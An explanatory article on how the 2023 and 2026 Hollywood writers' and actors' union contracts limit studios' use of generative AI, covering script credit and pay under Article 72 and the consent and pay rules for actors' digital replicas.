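# The 2023 Hollywood writers' and actors' contracts as negotiated limits on generative AI

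## The unions, the studios and the 2023 strikes

In 2023 two Hollywood unions went on strike against the major American studios and streaming services. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers, and the Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists (SAG-AFTRA) represents actors and other performers. Each strike ended in a new contract that limits what the companies may do with generative AI, software that learns patterns from data and produces new text, images, sound or video. The limits appear alongside rules on pay and hours in a collective agreement, a contract between a union and one or more employers that sets binding minimum terms for everyone doing the covered work. In 2026 both unions renewed their contracts until 2030, and SAG-AFTRA has also negotiated AI provisions for commercials, video games and animation. Because the rules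 came from bargaining rather than legislation, they bear on the wider question of whether workers could win limits on AI at the companies that develop it.

### How Hollywood bargaining works

Most people who make films and television are freelancers. A writer may spend ten weeks on a series for one studio, go months without work and then write a screenplay for another. An actor's job may last a day. An agreement with a single employer would do little for these workers, so each union negotiates its own contract for a whole craft across the industry. The WGA represents writers, SAG-AFTRA represents performers and the Directors Guild of America represents directors. Crews, drivers and musicians have their own unions.

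According to Dalton (2026), *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers*, the main studios, streamers and production companies bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) lists Amazon/MGM, Apple, Disney, NBCUniversal, Netflix, Paramount, Sony and Warner Bros. Discovery among them. These businesses differ and do not always want the same thing. In September 2023, 130 days into the writers' strike, the WGA (2023) told its members that some of the companies could already see a way to a deal while others could not. This is one side's account, written to steady its members, but it is consistent with joint bargaining, in which the companies can offer only what they can agree on.

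A contract binds only the companies that sign it, known as signatories, so a company that has not signed has no duties under it, however it uses AI. Some signatories are smaller producers that negotiate their own terms with the union. During the 2023 actors' strike, a number of producers signed interim agreements. SAG-AFTRA (2023) told members that the terms of these agreements would merge into the main contract once members had ratified it.

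Scale is the minimum pay that a contract sets for a type of work; writers and actors in demand negotiate more. The WGA summary of the 2026 writers' contract puts the minimum for rewriting a high-budget screenplay from the first page at $57,500. A residual is a further payment that a company owes when it shows finished work again or takes it to another market. At the 2026 contract's first-year rates, writers' streaming residuals on a one-hour episode total $89,370 over three years if it was made for Netflix, Amazon or Disney+, and $53,622 if it was made for Apple's service. The companies also pay a percentage of writers' earnings into shared health and pension funds, which cover writers as they move between employers. In mid-2025 a writer had to earn $46,759 in a year to qualify for health coverage, and could build up credits to extend it between jobs. A writer who loses a job therefore loses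 the fee, any residuals, and the health and pension contributions.

The contracts run for a fixed term, usually three years, but in 2026 both unions agreed to four. According to *Summer 2026* (2026), an issue of SAG-AFTRA's magazine, the studios and streamers proposed the extra year for stability, and the union accepted it only after the employers made it worthwhile. The AI rules that the parties wrote in the spring of 2026 will therefore have to last until 2030.

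Hollywood agreements generally bar strikes while they are in force, so a union has the most leverage when its agreement expires. The old terms can still apply after that. In November 2023 SAG-AFTRA told members that most of the 2020 contracts would remain in effect if they voted the new deal down. The important exception was arbitration, the use of binding private hearings to settle contract disputes. For anything that happened after the old contracts ended, the union could go to arbitration only if the producers separately agreed.

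### The duty to bargain

The federal National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment with the union that represents their employees. The Act does not cover independent contractors, but Hollywood's freelancers generally count as employees for the length of each job. An employer that refuses to negotiate, or only pretends to, risks an unfair labor practice charge filed with the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act.

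The duty to bargain requires both sides to negotiate in good faith, but neither has to accept a proposal or make a concession. Before the 2023 vote, SAG-AFTRA warned its members that the AMPTP had to bargain but that a "no" vote would not bring it back to negotiations by any set date.

Studios and unions must bargain over pay and working conditions, which are called mandatory subjects. Since the Supreme Court's *Borg-Warner* decision of 1958, either side may raise other lawful subjects, but neither may hold up a contract by insisting on them. Paying an actor for the use of a digital copy is clearly a mandatory subject, but it would be much harder to argue that the choice of which films a studio makes, or which software a technology company sells, is one too.

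### The writers' demands and the first offer

The writers' main contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), expired on May 1, 2023. A WGA (2023) chart records both sides' positions that day. The guild wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting literary material, the contract's term for covered writing such as a story, teleplay or screenplay. It also wanted to bar the use of AI output as source material, meaning existing work that a writer adapts, and to stop anyone from training AI on writing covered by the MBA. The AMPTP rejected these proposals and offered "annual meetings to discuss advancements in technology."

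AI was a new demand in a large dispute over money and jobs, and it took up one row of that chart. Much of the rest concerned streaming and the size of writing staffs. The WGA wanted at least six writers on a series still in development and as many as twelve on one in production, with guaranteed weeks of work. It also wanted residuals that would rise with a streaming program's audience. By the guild's account, the AMPTP rejected both proposals and made no counteroffer. The guild asked for minimum pay to rise by 6%, 5% and 5% over three years, and the companies offered 4%, 3% and 2%. It valued its whole package at about $429 million a year and the companies' offer at about $86 million. These are the union's figures, and the chart leaves out the companies' reasons.

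The strike began on May 2 and lasted 148 days, during which the companies changed their position on AI. On August 11 the AMPTP offered the guild a new package, and in a press release the AMPTP (2023) advertised its "unprecedented terms" on generative AI, data transparency and minimum staffing. According to a dated list of the exchanges, also from the AMPTP (2023), the guild presented a revised AI proposal on August 16 and the companies responded with a revised counterproposal the next day. The guild was unimpressed, and in its September message the WGA counted only one AMPTP proposal since the strike began, the one of August 11. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on September 24, according to Gizmodo (2023).

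Within about fifteen weeks, the companies had gone from offering a yearly meeting to offering contract language. It is harder to say how much of that change the strike caused. The WGA (2023), summarizing the deal for members, credited the strike and wrote that the companies had refused to engage on most issues beforehand. The timing supports the guild's account. But ChatGPT was only five months old when the talks broke down, and companies that had barely begun to use such tools may have been slow to commit for reasons that had little to do with the guild. The companies might have made some concessions without a strike, though probably not as many or as soon.

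### The actors and the dispute over scanning

SAG-AFTRA called its own strike on July 13, 2023, after its contract with the AMPTP had expired. While the WGA had opened with prohibitions on AI, SAG-AFTRA asked for informed consent and fair compensation, which would let a company go ahead if the performer agreed and the company paid. The union wanted this rule to apply whenever a company used a digital replica (a digital copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness) for a performance the person did not give, or used AI to change a real performance substantially.

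The studios' first offer in return is disputed. When the union announced the strike, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the AMPTP had proposed to scan background actors (the people who fill crowds and streets), give them one day's pay and let the company own the scan. Gizmodo reported that the union said the company would own it "for the rest of eternity." Four days later, the union wrote that the offer was half a day's pay. It said the companies also wanted to use the likeness for any purpose without consent, alter the dialogue of principal performers (those in speaking and featured roles), and train AI systems on performances without paying for them.

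The AMPTP called the scanning claim false in a statement that appears in Next TV's *Hollywood Actors Strike, Say Producers Proposed Tangible Today, Super-Scary, Here-and-Now Plan*. It said its current proposal let a company use a background actor's replica only in the film for which the company had employed that actor. Any other use would need the actor's consent and a separate negotiation, with a minimum payment. In another statement that July, the AMPTP described a "groundbreaking" proposal that required consent for creating and using replicas and for digitally altering a performance.

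The exact offer remains uncertain because none of these statements quotes the proposed clause, and the union's figure changed from a day to half a day. The denial refers only to the "current" proposal, so an earlier one may have been harsher, and its assurance about bargaining and payment applies to other films. Under that wording, a producer might still have been able to scan an extra on Monday and fill the same film's crowd scenes with copies for the rest of the week, with no further pay. For people hired by the day, that could be a greater loss than reuse in other films.

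AI came second in SAG-AFTRA's public list of grievances, after wages and ahead of streaming income. The union wanted an 11% raise in the first year, and the AMPTP offered 5%. The union also wanted casts to share in the revenue from their work on streaming platforms, which the companies rejected outright. The strike lasted 118 days, according to CBS News' *SAG-AFTRA members approve labor deal with Hollywood studios*, and the union suspended it at 12:01 a.m. on November 9. The settlement gave actors a first-year raise of 7% immediately and another 4% the following July.

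SAG-AFTRA valued the whole settlement at $1.014 billion over its term. The AMPTP had already described the offer that the union turned down in July as worth more than $1 billion. Each side calculated its own total, and the two may not count the same things, so they cannot be used to measure how much money the strike added.

### The votes and the contracts that followed

The writers ratified their contract by 8,435 votes to 90, according to WGA's *2023 MBA Ratified* (2023). Support was lower among the actors, with 78.33% voting yes on a turnout of 38.15%. All 145,000 members of the actors' union could vote, as Fortune (2023) reported, although only about 60,000 film and television actors had been on strike and worked under the contract. Roughly 55,000 people voted, and the published tally does not separate those who worked under the contract from those who did not. Members of both unions cast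 a single vote on the entire package, so neither result measures support for the AI terms on their own.

The WGA and SAG-AFTRA renewed their contracts in 2026 without a strike. WGA members approved their new contract in April. SAG-AFTRA members approved theirs on June 4 with 91.42% in favor, though Screen Daily reported that turnout was only 19.3%.

SAG-AFTRA deals with other employers outside film and scripted television. It negotiates commercials contracts with the Joint Policy Committee, which represents national advertisers and advertising agencies. Members ratified the current three-year versions in May 2025, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025). For video games, the union bargains with a group of companies that includes Activision, Electronic Arts and Epic Games, as Cayanan reported in *SAG-AFTRA, Video Game Employers Reach Tentative Agreement on Interactive Media Contract*. That agreement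 ended a strike of nearly a year, and members ratified it on July 9, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025). GamesBeat (2025) calls it a three-year deal, and the full text has "2022-2028" in its title. The union negotiates television animation contracts with the AMPTP. Members ratified two four-year animation contracts on October 29, 2026, with terms that apply retroactively from July 1, according to Ray (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*.

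The table gives the term of each contract. The 2023 film and television contracts last less than three years because they start with the settlements and end in the spring and summer of 2026. TV Technology's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve New Contract* (2023) gives November 9, 2023, as the start date of the actors' contract.

| Contract | Parties | Term | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA 2023 | WGA and AMPTP companies | September 25, 2023 to May 1, 2026 | Writing for film, television and streaming |
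| MBA 2026 | WGA and AMPTP companies | May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030 | Same as MBA 2023 |
| TV/Theatrical 2023 | SAG-AFTRA and AMPTP companies | November 9, 2023 to June 30, 2026 | Performing in films, scripted television and streaming programs |
| TV/Theatrical 2026 | SAG-AFTRA and AMPTP companies | July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030 | Same as TV/Theatrical 2023 |
| Commercials 2025 | SAG-AFTRA and the Joint Policy Committee | Three years from spring 2025 | Performing in commercials, including audio commercials |
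| Video games 2025 (Interactive Media Agreement) | SAG-AFTRA and game companies | Ratified July 9, 2025; runs into 2028 | Voice acting, motion capture and stunts for games |
| Television animation 2026 | SAG-AFTRA and AMPTP companies | July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030 | Voice acting in animated television, including basic cable |

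## Scripts: authorship, credit and pay when AI produces text

The parties added the writers' rules on AI to the MBA in 2023 as Article 72 (WGA, 2023). Paragraphs A to E cover scripts, paragraph F reserves both sides' legal positions, including on AI training, and paragraph G provides for meetings. At the 2026 renewal, the parties amended only paragraph G, adding a duty to notify the guild of certain training licenses (WGA, 2026). The script rules of September 2023 therefore stay in force unchanged until May 2030.

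### Who counts as a writer

Paragraph A defines generative AI in the usual way, as software that learns patterns from data and produces content, and names ChatGPT, Llama, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. The definition excludes "traditional AI," such as the technology behind computer-generated imagery and visual effects, and software "programmed to perform operational and analytical functions." The parties acknowledged that definitions vary and wrote only that the term "generally" has this meaning. Because the definition depends on what the software does, it also covers products released after 2023.

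Under paragraph B, neither kind of AI is a person, so neither can be a "writer" or "professional writer." Text that AI produces is therefore not literary material under the 2023 contract or any earlier one.

Much of the MBA depends on the term "literary material." The contract sets minimum prices for writing and buying it, and the people who wrote it compete for screen credit and the residuals that come with it. The category is broad. WGA East's *Proposed Amendments to Screen Credits Manual* (2018) lists stories, treatments, screenplays, dialogue, sketches, plots, outlines and narrative synopses, among other things. A studio cannot claim that a chatbot's text, whether a two-page outline or a full screenplay, was the first piece of writing on a project.

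But a company also owes no minimum fee for text outside the category. Paragraph B keeps software from taking a writer's place in the credits, but it does not regulate the software's output until the company gives it to a writer.

### What follows when a company hands over AI text

Paragraph C applies when a company gives a writer text that generative AI produced and instructs the writer to use it as the basis for literary material. The text must not have been "previously published or exploited," so the paragraph doesn't cover AI-generated books that have already been published. The company must tell the writer that AI produced the text and may not use the text to reduce the writer's pay, claim to credit or separated rights.

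The MBA sets a lower price for a screenplay when the company gives the writer existing work to start from, called assigned material, and a much lower price for rewriting an existing screenplay. AI text does not count as assigned material, so the company has to pay as if the writer had started with nothing.

Credit depends partly on whether a film has source material, which the 2018 draft of the guild's credits manual limits to previously published or exploited work, such as a novel. If it does, the screenwriter may lose story credit. An unpublished AI draft cannot have this effect, because paragraph C bars companies from counting it as source material.

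Credits affect both reputation and income. A writer's standing in the industry depends on the number and quality of scripts that carry their name, according to WGA East's *Screen Credits Manual*. Under WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026), the credited writers of a film share 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts when the film goes to television or streaming. They also share a $12,500 fee for the right to publish the script. Under the 2026 contract, a television writer with only a "Teleplay by" credit now receives the full story-and-teleplay residual if no other writer has a story credit. Losing a story credit to an AI outline would therefore reduce a television writer's residuals less than it once might have, though it could still hurt the writer's standing.

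Separated rights are rights and payments that go to the writer of original material even though the company owns the script. For film writers, WGA East's *Separated Rights* lists rights to publish the work and stage it as a play, payments for sequels, a guaranteed rewrite and a chance to reacquire the material. WGA's *Theatrical Separated Rights* explains that if the film is never made, the writer may produce a stage version five years after the contract date. The writer also receives a "Based On Characters Created By" credit on any sequel in theaters. Television writers keep more rights because, according to the WGA's television guide, they own everything that the company does not specifically acquire, including the stage, film, book and merchandising rights.

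These rights depend on having originated the story, and they can be worth more than the original fee if a film or series succeeds. Under the 2026 memorandum, in certain film cases, the company has 30 days to object after the guild notifies it that a credited writer qualifies, up from 20 days before 2026. The company must attach a copy of the assigned material to its objection. Without paragraph C, it could attach an outline that an executive had generated with AI.

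The disclosure duty is narrower than the rules on pay and credit. The company must inform the writer who receives the AI text, but paragraph C does not require it to tell the guild or the audience. It also does not clearly require the company to tell the next writer on the project, who receives a human writer's revision of the AI draft. The WGA's 2023 summary describes the duty more broadly, as covering any materials that "incorporate AI-generated material," but also states that the memorandum controls if the two conflict.

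### Example 1 in dollars

The parties included two examples in paragraph C. In Example 1, a company gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay, with no other material, and tells A to rewrite it. The company must pay A at least the minimum for a whole screenplay, plus the extra amount for a screenplay with no assigned material. The company later hires Writer B to rewrite A's version. B receives the ordinary minimum for a rewrite, and A's script counts when the guild determines credit.

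For a film that costs $5 million or more, AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) lists a screenplay minimum of $103,822, an extra amount of $23,077 and an ordinary rewrite fee of $46,152 in the year to May 1, 2027. A therefore receives at least $126,899, the same minimum a company would owe A for an original screenplay with no AI draft and no separate treatment (a prose version of the story). Compared with the rewrite fee, the rule is worth $80,747 to A.

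The table compares Example 1 with what would happen if an AI draft counted as an existing screenplay. Contributions to the writers' pension, health and parental benefit funds add 27.75% in the first contract year.

| Cost to the company | If the AI draft counted as a screenplay | Under Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Writer A | $46,152 | $126,899 |
| Writer B | $46,152 | $46,152 |
| Total fees | $92,304 | $173,051 |
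| Fees plus fund contributions | $117,918 | $221,073 |

Including contributions, the company gives up about $103,000 in savings. For a film that costs less than $5 million, A receives $61,990 by the same calculation, compared with $30,273 for a rewrite.

The new $57,500 minimum for a "page-one rewrite" covers jobs in which the company directs the writer to replace all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. That could describe A's job well, but the fee is $69,399 less than the one required in Example 1. The minimum applies only if the writer's contract uses the term "page-one rewrite."

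Writer A may be entitled to a further payment. When a company hires a writer for a first draft at no more than 225% of the minimum (about $285,500 here), it must also hire that writer for a rewrite. The WGA tells members on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, updated in November 2026, that a writer in A's position would count as "the first writer of the screenplay." On that reading, A could claim another $46,152. Example 1 does not address this, however, and a company might argue that the guarantee does not apply.

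Example 2 applies the same reasoning to television. A company gives Writer A an AI-produced story and asks for a teleplay based on it. For an hour-long network drama, the minimum is $31,225 for a teleplay alone and $47,460 for a story and teleplay together. The company has to pay the higher amount, so it cannot save the $16,235 difference by using an AI story.

Both examples concern writers who earn the minimum for a complete script. A writer who usually receives $500,000 has less protection, because a studio could use the AI draft as a reason to offer $350,000, which is still far above the contract minimum. Neither example covers a writer paid by the week. The weekly minimum for film is $7,511, so six weeks of revisions at that rate would cost $45,066. Other MBA provisions might entitle the writer to more, but Article 72 does not settle the question.

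### Whether AI "can't write or rewrite"

When the guild announced the deal, it told members that "AI can't write or rewrite literary material." *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces this summary above the full clause. The summary keeps the wording of the guild's opening demand for a ban, as recorded by the law firm McGuireWoods. The contract instead excludes whatever AI writes from the definition of literary material. The summary is true under that definition, but a member could easily take it to mean that studios may not use AI to generate scripts.

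Studios may use AI to generate scripts. The law firm Akin Gump, in *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, reads Article 72 of the writers' contract as allowing a company to give writers AI text if it meets the conditions on disclosure, pay and credit. An executive could generate fifty versions of a thriller, pick one and hire a writer to rework it. Article 72 would entitle the writer to a first writer's fee rather than a discounted one, but not to control over the premise, characters and ending, which the executive would already have chosen.

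The guild's current guidance, a 2026 page for members, is more exact. It states that no text from AI "can be considered literary material" and that a company cannot give a writer an AI screenplay and pay a rewrite fee. Both statements match the contract.

A greater weakness is that nothing in paragraphs A to E requires a studio to hire a writer. If a studio generates a screenplay with AI and films it unchanged, paragraph C does not apply because nobody has given the text to a writer. Paragraph B establishes that the text is not literary material, and paragraph E only protects writers from having to use AI.

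The directors' contract instead requires companies to assign guild members' duties to a person, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). The article describes the directors' terms as simpler and less protective overall, and they lack the writers' detailed rules on pay and credit. But they appear stronger than the writers' terms in one respect, because they require a person to do the job even when a production would rather not use one.

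Fortune (2023) reported that many experts saw the writers' deal as a forerunner of other labor battles. Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology at Babson College, told the magazine he hoped the deal would become a model for other creative industries.

John Rogers, a WGA West board member who had studied AI for the guild, defended the clause on principle in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms in WGA Deal Set Guardrails for the Industry*, arguing that AI output is neither creative work nor literary material. His argument explains paragraph B well, but it does not answer the objection that a studio may be willing to film such output anyway. The screenwriter John August called the protections "groundbreaking" but pointed out that they bind only film and television studios, not the companies that do most of the work on AI.

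### AI text that someone has already published

Paragraph C's protections cover only AI text that nobody has previously published or exploited, a limit that *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* identifies as a flaw. The limit follows from the ordinary treatment of source material. If a studio hires a writer to adapt a published novel, the novel is source material, and the parties made no exception for novels produced by AI.

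A studio could try to get around this provision by posting an AI-generated story online and then hiring a writer to adapt it. To prevent this, each company agreed not to publish or exploit AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision." The guild would have to show why the company published the story, which could be difficult if the company had also tried to sell it.

The promise covers only what the company itself publishes, so it does not apply when a studio buys the film rights to an AI-generated novel published by an unrelated party. Paragraph C would also not require the company to tell the screenwriter how the book was produced. At current rates the writer would lose the $23,077 for working without assigned material, which is much less than the loss from a rewrite fee. Losing the story credit and the separated rights could be the larger loss.

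### Why studios want a human author

Studios have their own reason to put a writer on an AI-generated script, because US copyright law protects only work with a human author and their business depends on owning what they make.

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office published the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone did not give users enough control over the output to be its authors. People can still claim copyright in what they contribute themselves, including their own writing where it remains recognizable in the output and their creative changes to the AI text. The Office decides case by case how much protection a work receives.

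The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the human-author requirement two months later in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register copyright in an image, naming his AI system as its only author. He relied partly on the work-made-for-hire rule, which treats an employer as the legal author of its employees' work. Studios own most commissioned scripts under this rule. The court held that the rule does not remove the need for a human creator. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026. Because Thaler had named no human author, the case did not settle how much human work copyright requires.

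A studio that filmed an unedited AI screenplay could still own the copyright in the photography and music, but it might be unable to stop a competitor from reusing the plot and dialogue. That would be a serious problem for a studio hoping to build a franchise, but a much smaller one for a company making cheap, short-lived programs. Once Writer A has reworked the script, the studio can claim copyright in the parts A wrote, though a light revision would leave much of the text unprotected.

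LRI Online's *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from a newsletter for employers, argues that Article 72 is not necessarily a union victory because copyright already gave studios a reason to involve human writers. It also states that neither side tried to ban AI outright, but this claim overlooks the guild's opening demands.

The point about copyright is a good one, but it does not explain the $126,899 price. A studio that needed a human author could have paid $46,152 for a rewrite or $23,077 for a polish, which covers changes to dialogue, narration and action. The newsletter also raised the possibility that the Copyright Office would change its position before the contract expired in 2026. The Office did not, but the pay rule would still apply if Congress or the courts changed the law before 2030.

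### When writers use AI themselves

A writer must get the company's consent before using generative AI. Paragraph D also requires the writer to follow company policies, such as those on privacy, security and copyright. It applies the same policies to scripts that companies buy from professional writers. The company may refuse any use of AI, including uses that could weaken its copyright.

Writers must ask the company before using AI, but if it agrees, they keep their full pay and credit. Under Paragraph C, the resulting text counts as literary material even if it contains AI passages, and the company cannot use the software's contribution as a reason to reduce the fee. A studio can generate as many drafts as it likes with AI without asking a writer.

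Paragraph E bars a company from requiring writers to use a text generator as a condition of employment. A studio cannot require a writer to draft scenes with ChatGPT, for example, but it can require the use of a program that generates no text, such as a plagiarism detector. The rule clearly prohibits an explicit order but probably gives writers less protection from indirect pressure. A studio might set a two-week deadline that is realistic only with AI, or prefer to rehire writers who use it. A freelancer who wants another job may find it hard to object.

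Some writers use AI without being asked. Jampol (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of Authorship*, an article from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that some rely on it for ideas, outlines and even full scripts. The article gives no figures and does not separate writers who had permission from those who did not.

The protection in paragraph C applies only to use "with the consent of the Company." If a writer secretly delivers a chatbot's screenplay, the company could argue that it owes no minimum fee because the script is not literary material. A more typical script might combine three AI-written scenes with ninety pages of the writer's own work. Article 72 contains no method for dividing up such a script and no specific penalty. The studio also risks claiming copyright in passages that the law does not protect.

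WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, recommends checking the employer's policy, including its rules on uploading scripts to outside models. Some services' terms allow whatever a writer uploads to be used as training data. The guide also warns that AI output may contain text that infringes someone else's copyright.

### Notes, script analysis and recorded pitches

According to the guild's guide, a company must disclose when AI generated the notes it gives a writer, meaning its comments and requests for changes. The contract supports this most clearly when the notes are detailed, because Paragraph C applies if the company gives the writer AI text as "the basis for writing literary material." A six-page memo that sets out a new ending could meet that test, but a one-line comment that the second act is slow probably would not. An executive who reads AI notes and repeats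 them in a meeting has given the writer no written material.

Studios can also use AI to read scripts. Companies have long paid people to write coverage, a short report that summarizes a script and recommends whether to pursue it. A company might argue that software doing this job is "analytical" and so falls outside the definition of generative AI. That argument seems weak for a chatbot, which writes the report using patterns it has learned, as paragraph A describes.

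However, the definition may make little difference, because nothing in paragraphs A to E prevents a studio from using AI to assess a script. The studio does not have to tell the writer it did so if the report stays inside the company. A poor assessment could end a project before any human at the studio has read it. Paragraph E also leaves unclear whether companies can require writers to use software that produces notes or coverage. It prohibits companies from requiring tools that write literary material and allows them to require tools that write nothing, but this software fits neither category.

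Writers usually pitch an idea aloud, before anyone has paid for it, and video-call software can now turn the pitch into a document. In its November 2026 guidance, the guild tells members to refuse AI transcription because it considers a transcript equivalent to leaving written material behind for free. This objection draws on its campaign against unpaid work. Article 72 has no rule on transcription. A studio could use the transcript to generate an outline of the writer's idea, and paragraph C would apply only if the studio later gave that outline to a writer to develop.

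## Digital copies of screen performers: consent and pay

Unlike the writers' rules, which concern text that may not resemble any particular person's work, the actors' rules are mostly about copies of identifiable people, so SAG-AFTRA bargained over permission and payment for each copy. The union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, says in SAG-AFTRA's *Your TV/Theatrical Contracts AI Questions — Answered* that in January 2023 the studios maintained they needed no consent to create or use replicas. Some performers had already signed contracts whose fine print let a producer use their "simulated likeness and voice." The union considered such clauses void but had no arbitration ruling to support that view, according to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*.

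SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) contains the new terms, which took full effect about three months after ratification. It allows producers to keep using digital effects "consistent with their historical practices."

### Employment-based and independently created replicas

Under the 2023 definition, an employment-based digital replica is a digital copy of a performer that a company makes in connection with the performer's job on a particular film or program. The performer must physically take part, and the purpose must be to portray the performer in footage or sound that he or she did not perform. The usual example is a replica made from a body scan on set, but the definition covers voices as well as faces.

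An independently created digital replica is a digital copy of a performer in a role that the producer has not hired that performer to play. It must give the clear impression of a real, identifiable performer. A studio might cast a retired star's likeness as a new detective or license a copy that a working actor already owns. The definition covers only replicas that play a character, so it seems to exclude a copy of an actor appearing as himself or herself. That actor would have to rely on state law.

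The employer owns any replica it makes during a production. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, compares this to film clips, which a studio also owns but may not reuse without the performer's consent and further pay. A replica that a studio makes for one film remains employment-based if used in another, so the studio can't avoid the stricter rules by calling it an independent copy.

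### Consent to the scan

A producer who wants to scan a performer must give at least 48 hours' notice, or notice at hiring if the session is less than 48 hours away. The performer's consent must be "clear and conspicuous," and the performer must sign or initial it separately from the rest of the contract. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) explains that capitals, bold type or a larger font can make a clause conspicuous, but a bold paragraph without its own signature is not enough.

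Time spent on a scan counts as work. If the performer is already working that day, the session is part of the workday. If not, the producer owes a full day's pay at the performer's daily rate or the contract minimum, whichever is higher. The producer owes only half a day's pay if the session lasts up to four hours and the producer has scheduled it to suit the performer. The producer owes nothing extra if the performer's guaranteed pay already covers that day.

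### Consent to use the replica

The producer also needs consent to use the copy in new footage or sound. If the copy is for the film the performer is working on, the performer can give this consent in the employment contract, again with a separate signature. A performer can therefore agree to the job, the scan and the use of the copy at the same time.

The consent must include a "reasonably specific description of the intended use." A clause that lets the producer use a copy to show the character falling from a bridge in the final chase would probably qualify, but one that allows any use the production requires probably would not. Some members worried that the word "reasonably" would let producers stay vague. The union said it was confident an arbitrator would insist on a specific description, though it cited legal precedent in general rather than any ruling on this clause. The producer must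 ask for consent again if it later wants to use the copy differently.

A producer who wants to use the replica in a different film must get the performer's consent and bargain separately over payment. The producer generally may not ask for this consent when hiring the performer for the first film, so the performer can refuse without losing that job.

The exception is for projects that the producer identifies from the beginning as a set, such as a trilogy. The performer can consent to all of them when first hired, provided the producer describes the intended use in each one. The consent is valid for a later film only if the performer also has a job on it or has died before its production begins. The union had objected to a broader version during the strike. According to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said in October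 2023 that the studios' offer would make actors sign away their likeness for any franchise. Under the final clause, a studio cannot use early consent to replace a living actor in the sequels. For a television series, under the union's guidance, the producer must identify and describe the use in each episode.

Consent continues after a performer's death unless the performer explicitly limited it. If the performer did not consent, the producer must ask whoever legally represents the performer's rights. If the producer cannot identify or find that person, the union decides. Some members asked why the union should have this power. SAG-AFTRA answered that the law protects a dead performer's likeness only weakly in films, even in California. It added that without the clause, a producer who could not find an estate might have gone ahead without asking anyone.

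Before using an independently created replica, the producer must bargain with the person and obtain written consent. The producer does not need consent if the First Amendment would protect the use. The contract's examples include parody, satire, criticism, docudramas and biographical works. The limits of this exception depend on constitutional law, which the parties did not try to settle. The exception does not apply to employment-based replicas, so a studio could not put a scan from an old production in a docudrama without the performer's consent.

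### Changes that need no consent

Producers also need consent to alter a performance digitally. Suppose an actor films a scene in which her character accepts a marriage proposal, and the studio later wants the character to refuse. The studio would have to give the actor a reasonably specific description of the change and get her permission before altering her mouth and voice.

The producer does not need consent to alter footage or sound, or to use a replica in the film for which it was made, when the footage or sound "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded." This exception lets an editor repair a shot without calling the actor, but its wording leaves room for dispute. The contract joins the three tests with "and/or," so matching the script might be enough even when the result differs from what the actor did during filming. If an actor dropped a line, for example, a producer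 might argue that restoring it with a replica keeps the scene substantially as scripted.

A second exception covers routine post-production, such as work on makeup, clothing, background noise, timing and continuity. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members, describes these exceptions as a way to let producers "fix it in post." Most are uncontroversial, but the list also includes "an adjustment in dialogue or narration." A broad reading of those words could undo much of the consent rule, though an arbitrator might read them more narrowly because they appear beside technical matters such as pitch and clarity.

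The 2023 contract also let producers adapt performances for particular markets without asking the actor. They could change an actor's lip movements and voice to match a foreign language, remove talk of a plane crash from the version shown on flights, or alter dialogue to suit another country's cultural norms.

The consent and pay rules for using a replica don't cover stunts that would seriously endanger a person, or scenes where viewers can't recognize the performer, such as when the character is masked. Studios customarily used digital technology for both before 2023. A stunt performer could still lose work to these digital effects.

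### How the producer calculates pay

Crabtree-Ireland has described a replica as an extension of the performer and its labor as the performer's labor, according to *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger* (America's Work Force Union Podcast, 2026). The pay rule follows this principle. When a producer uses a replica in scenes the performer would otherwise have played in person, the producer estimates how many production days those scenes would have taken and pays for that many days at the performer's daily rate or the contract minimum, whichever is higher.

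An actor might work on a low-budget film for one day and have a replica appear in scenes that would have taken four more. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026), a notice for independent filmmakers, gives a daily minimum of $834 for such films from July 1, 2026. The minimum for a full-budget studio film is higher. At the $834 minimum, the actor earns $834 for the day on set and $3,336 for the replica's four days, a total of $4,170. The contract treats the replica pay as wages, so the producer also owes pension and health contributions on it. At the 22% rate in force since September 2026, those contributions come to $734.

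The weekly minimum for the same kind of film is $2,896. At these rates, hiring an actor for a day and copying him for four costs $1,274 more in wages than hiring him for the week. The memorandum gives this case as an example of when replica pay is due: a performer hired for one day in a role that would once have gone to a weekly performer. A producer might still save money on crew, locations and travel, but not on the actor's minimum pay.

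The producer owes no extra pay if the performer's existing deal would have covered the same work done in person. The table shows how this varies by type of contract.

| Performer's deal and work on set | Work done by the replica | Extra pay for the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Low-budget film, daily minimum, one day | Scenes worth four more days | $3,336 |
| Daily rate of $2,000, one day | Scenes worth four more days | $8,000 |
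| One-week contract, one day | Scenes worth the rest of that week | None |
| Major guest role in a one-hour television episode, three days | Scenes worth three more days | None |
| Series regular, during the period the contract covers | Scenes that fit within the contracted work time | None |
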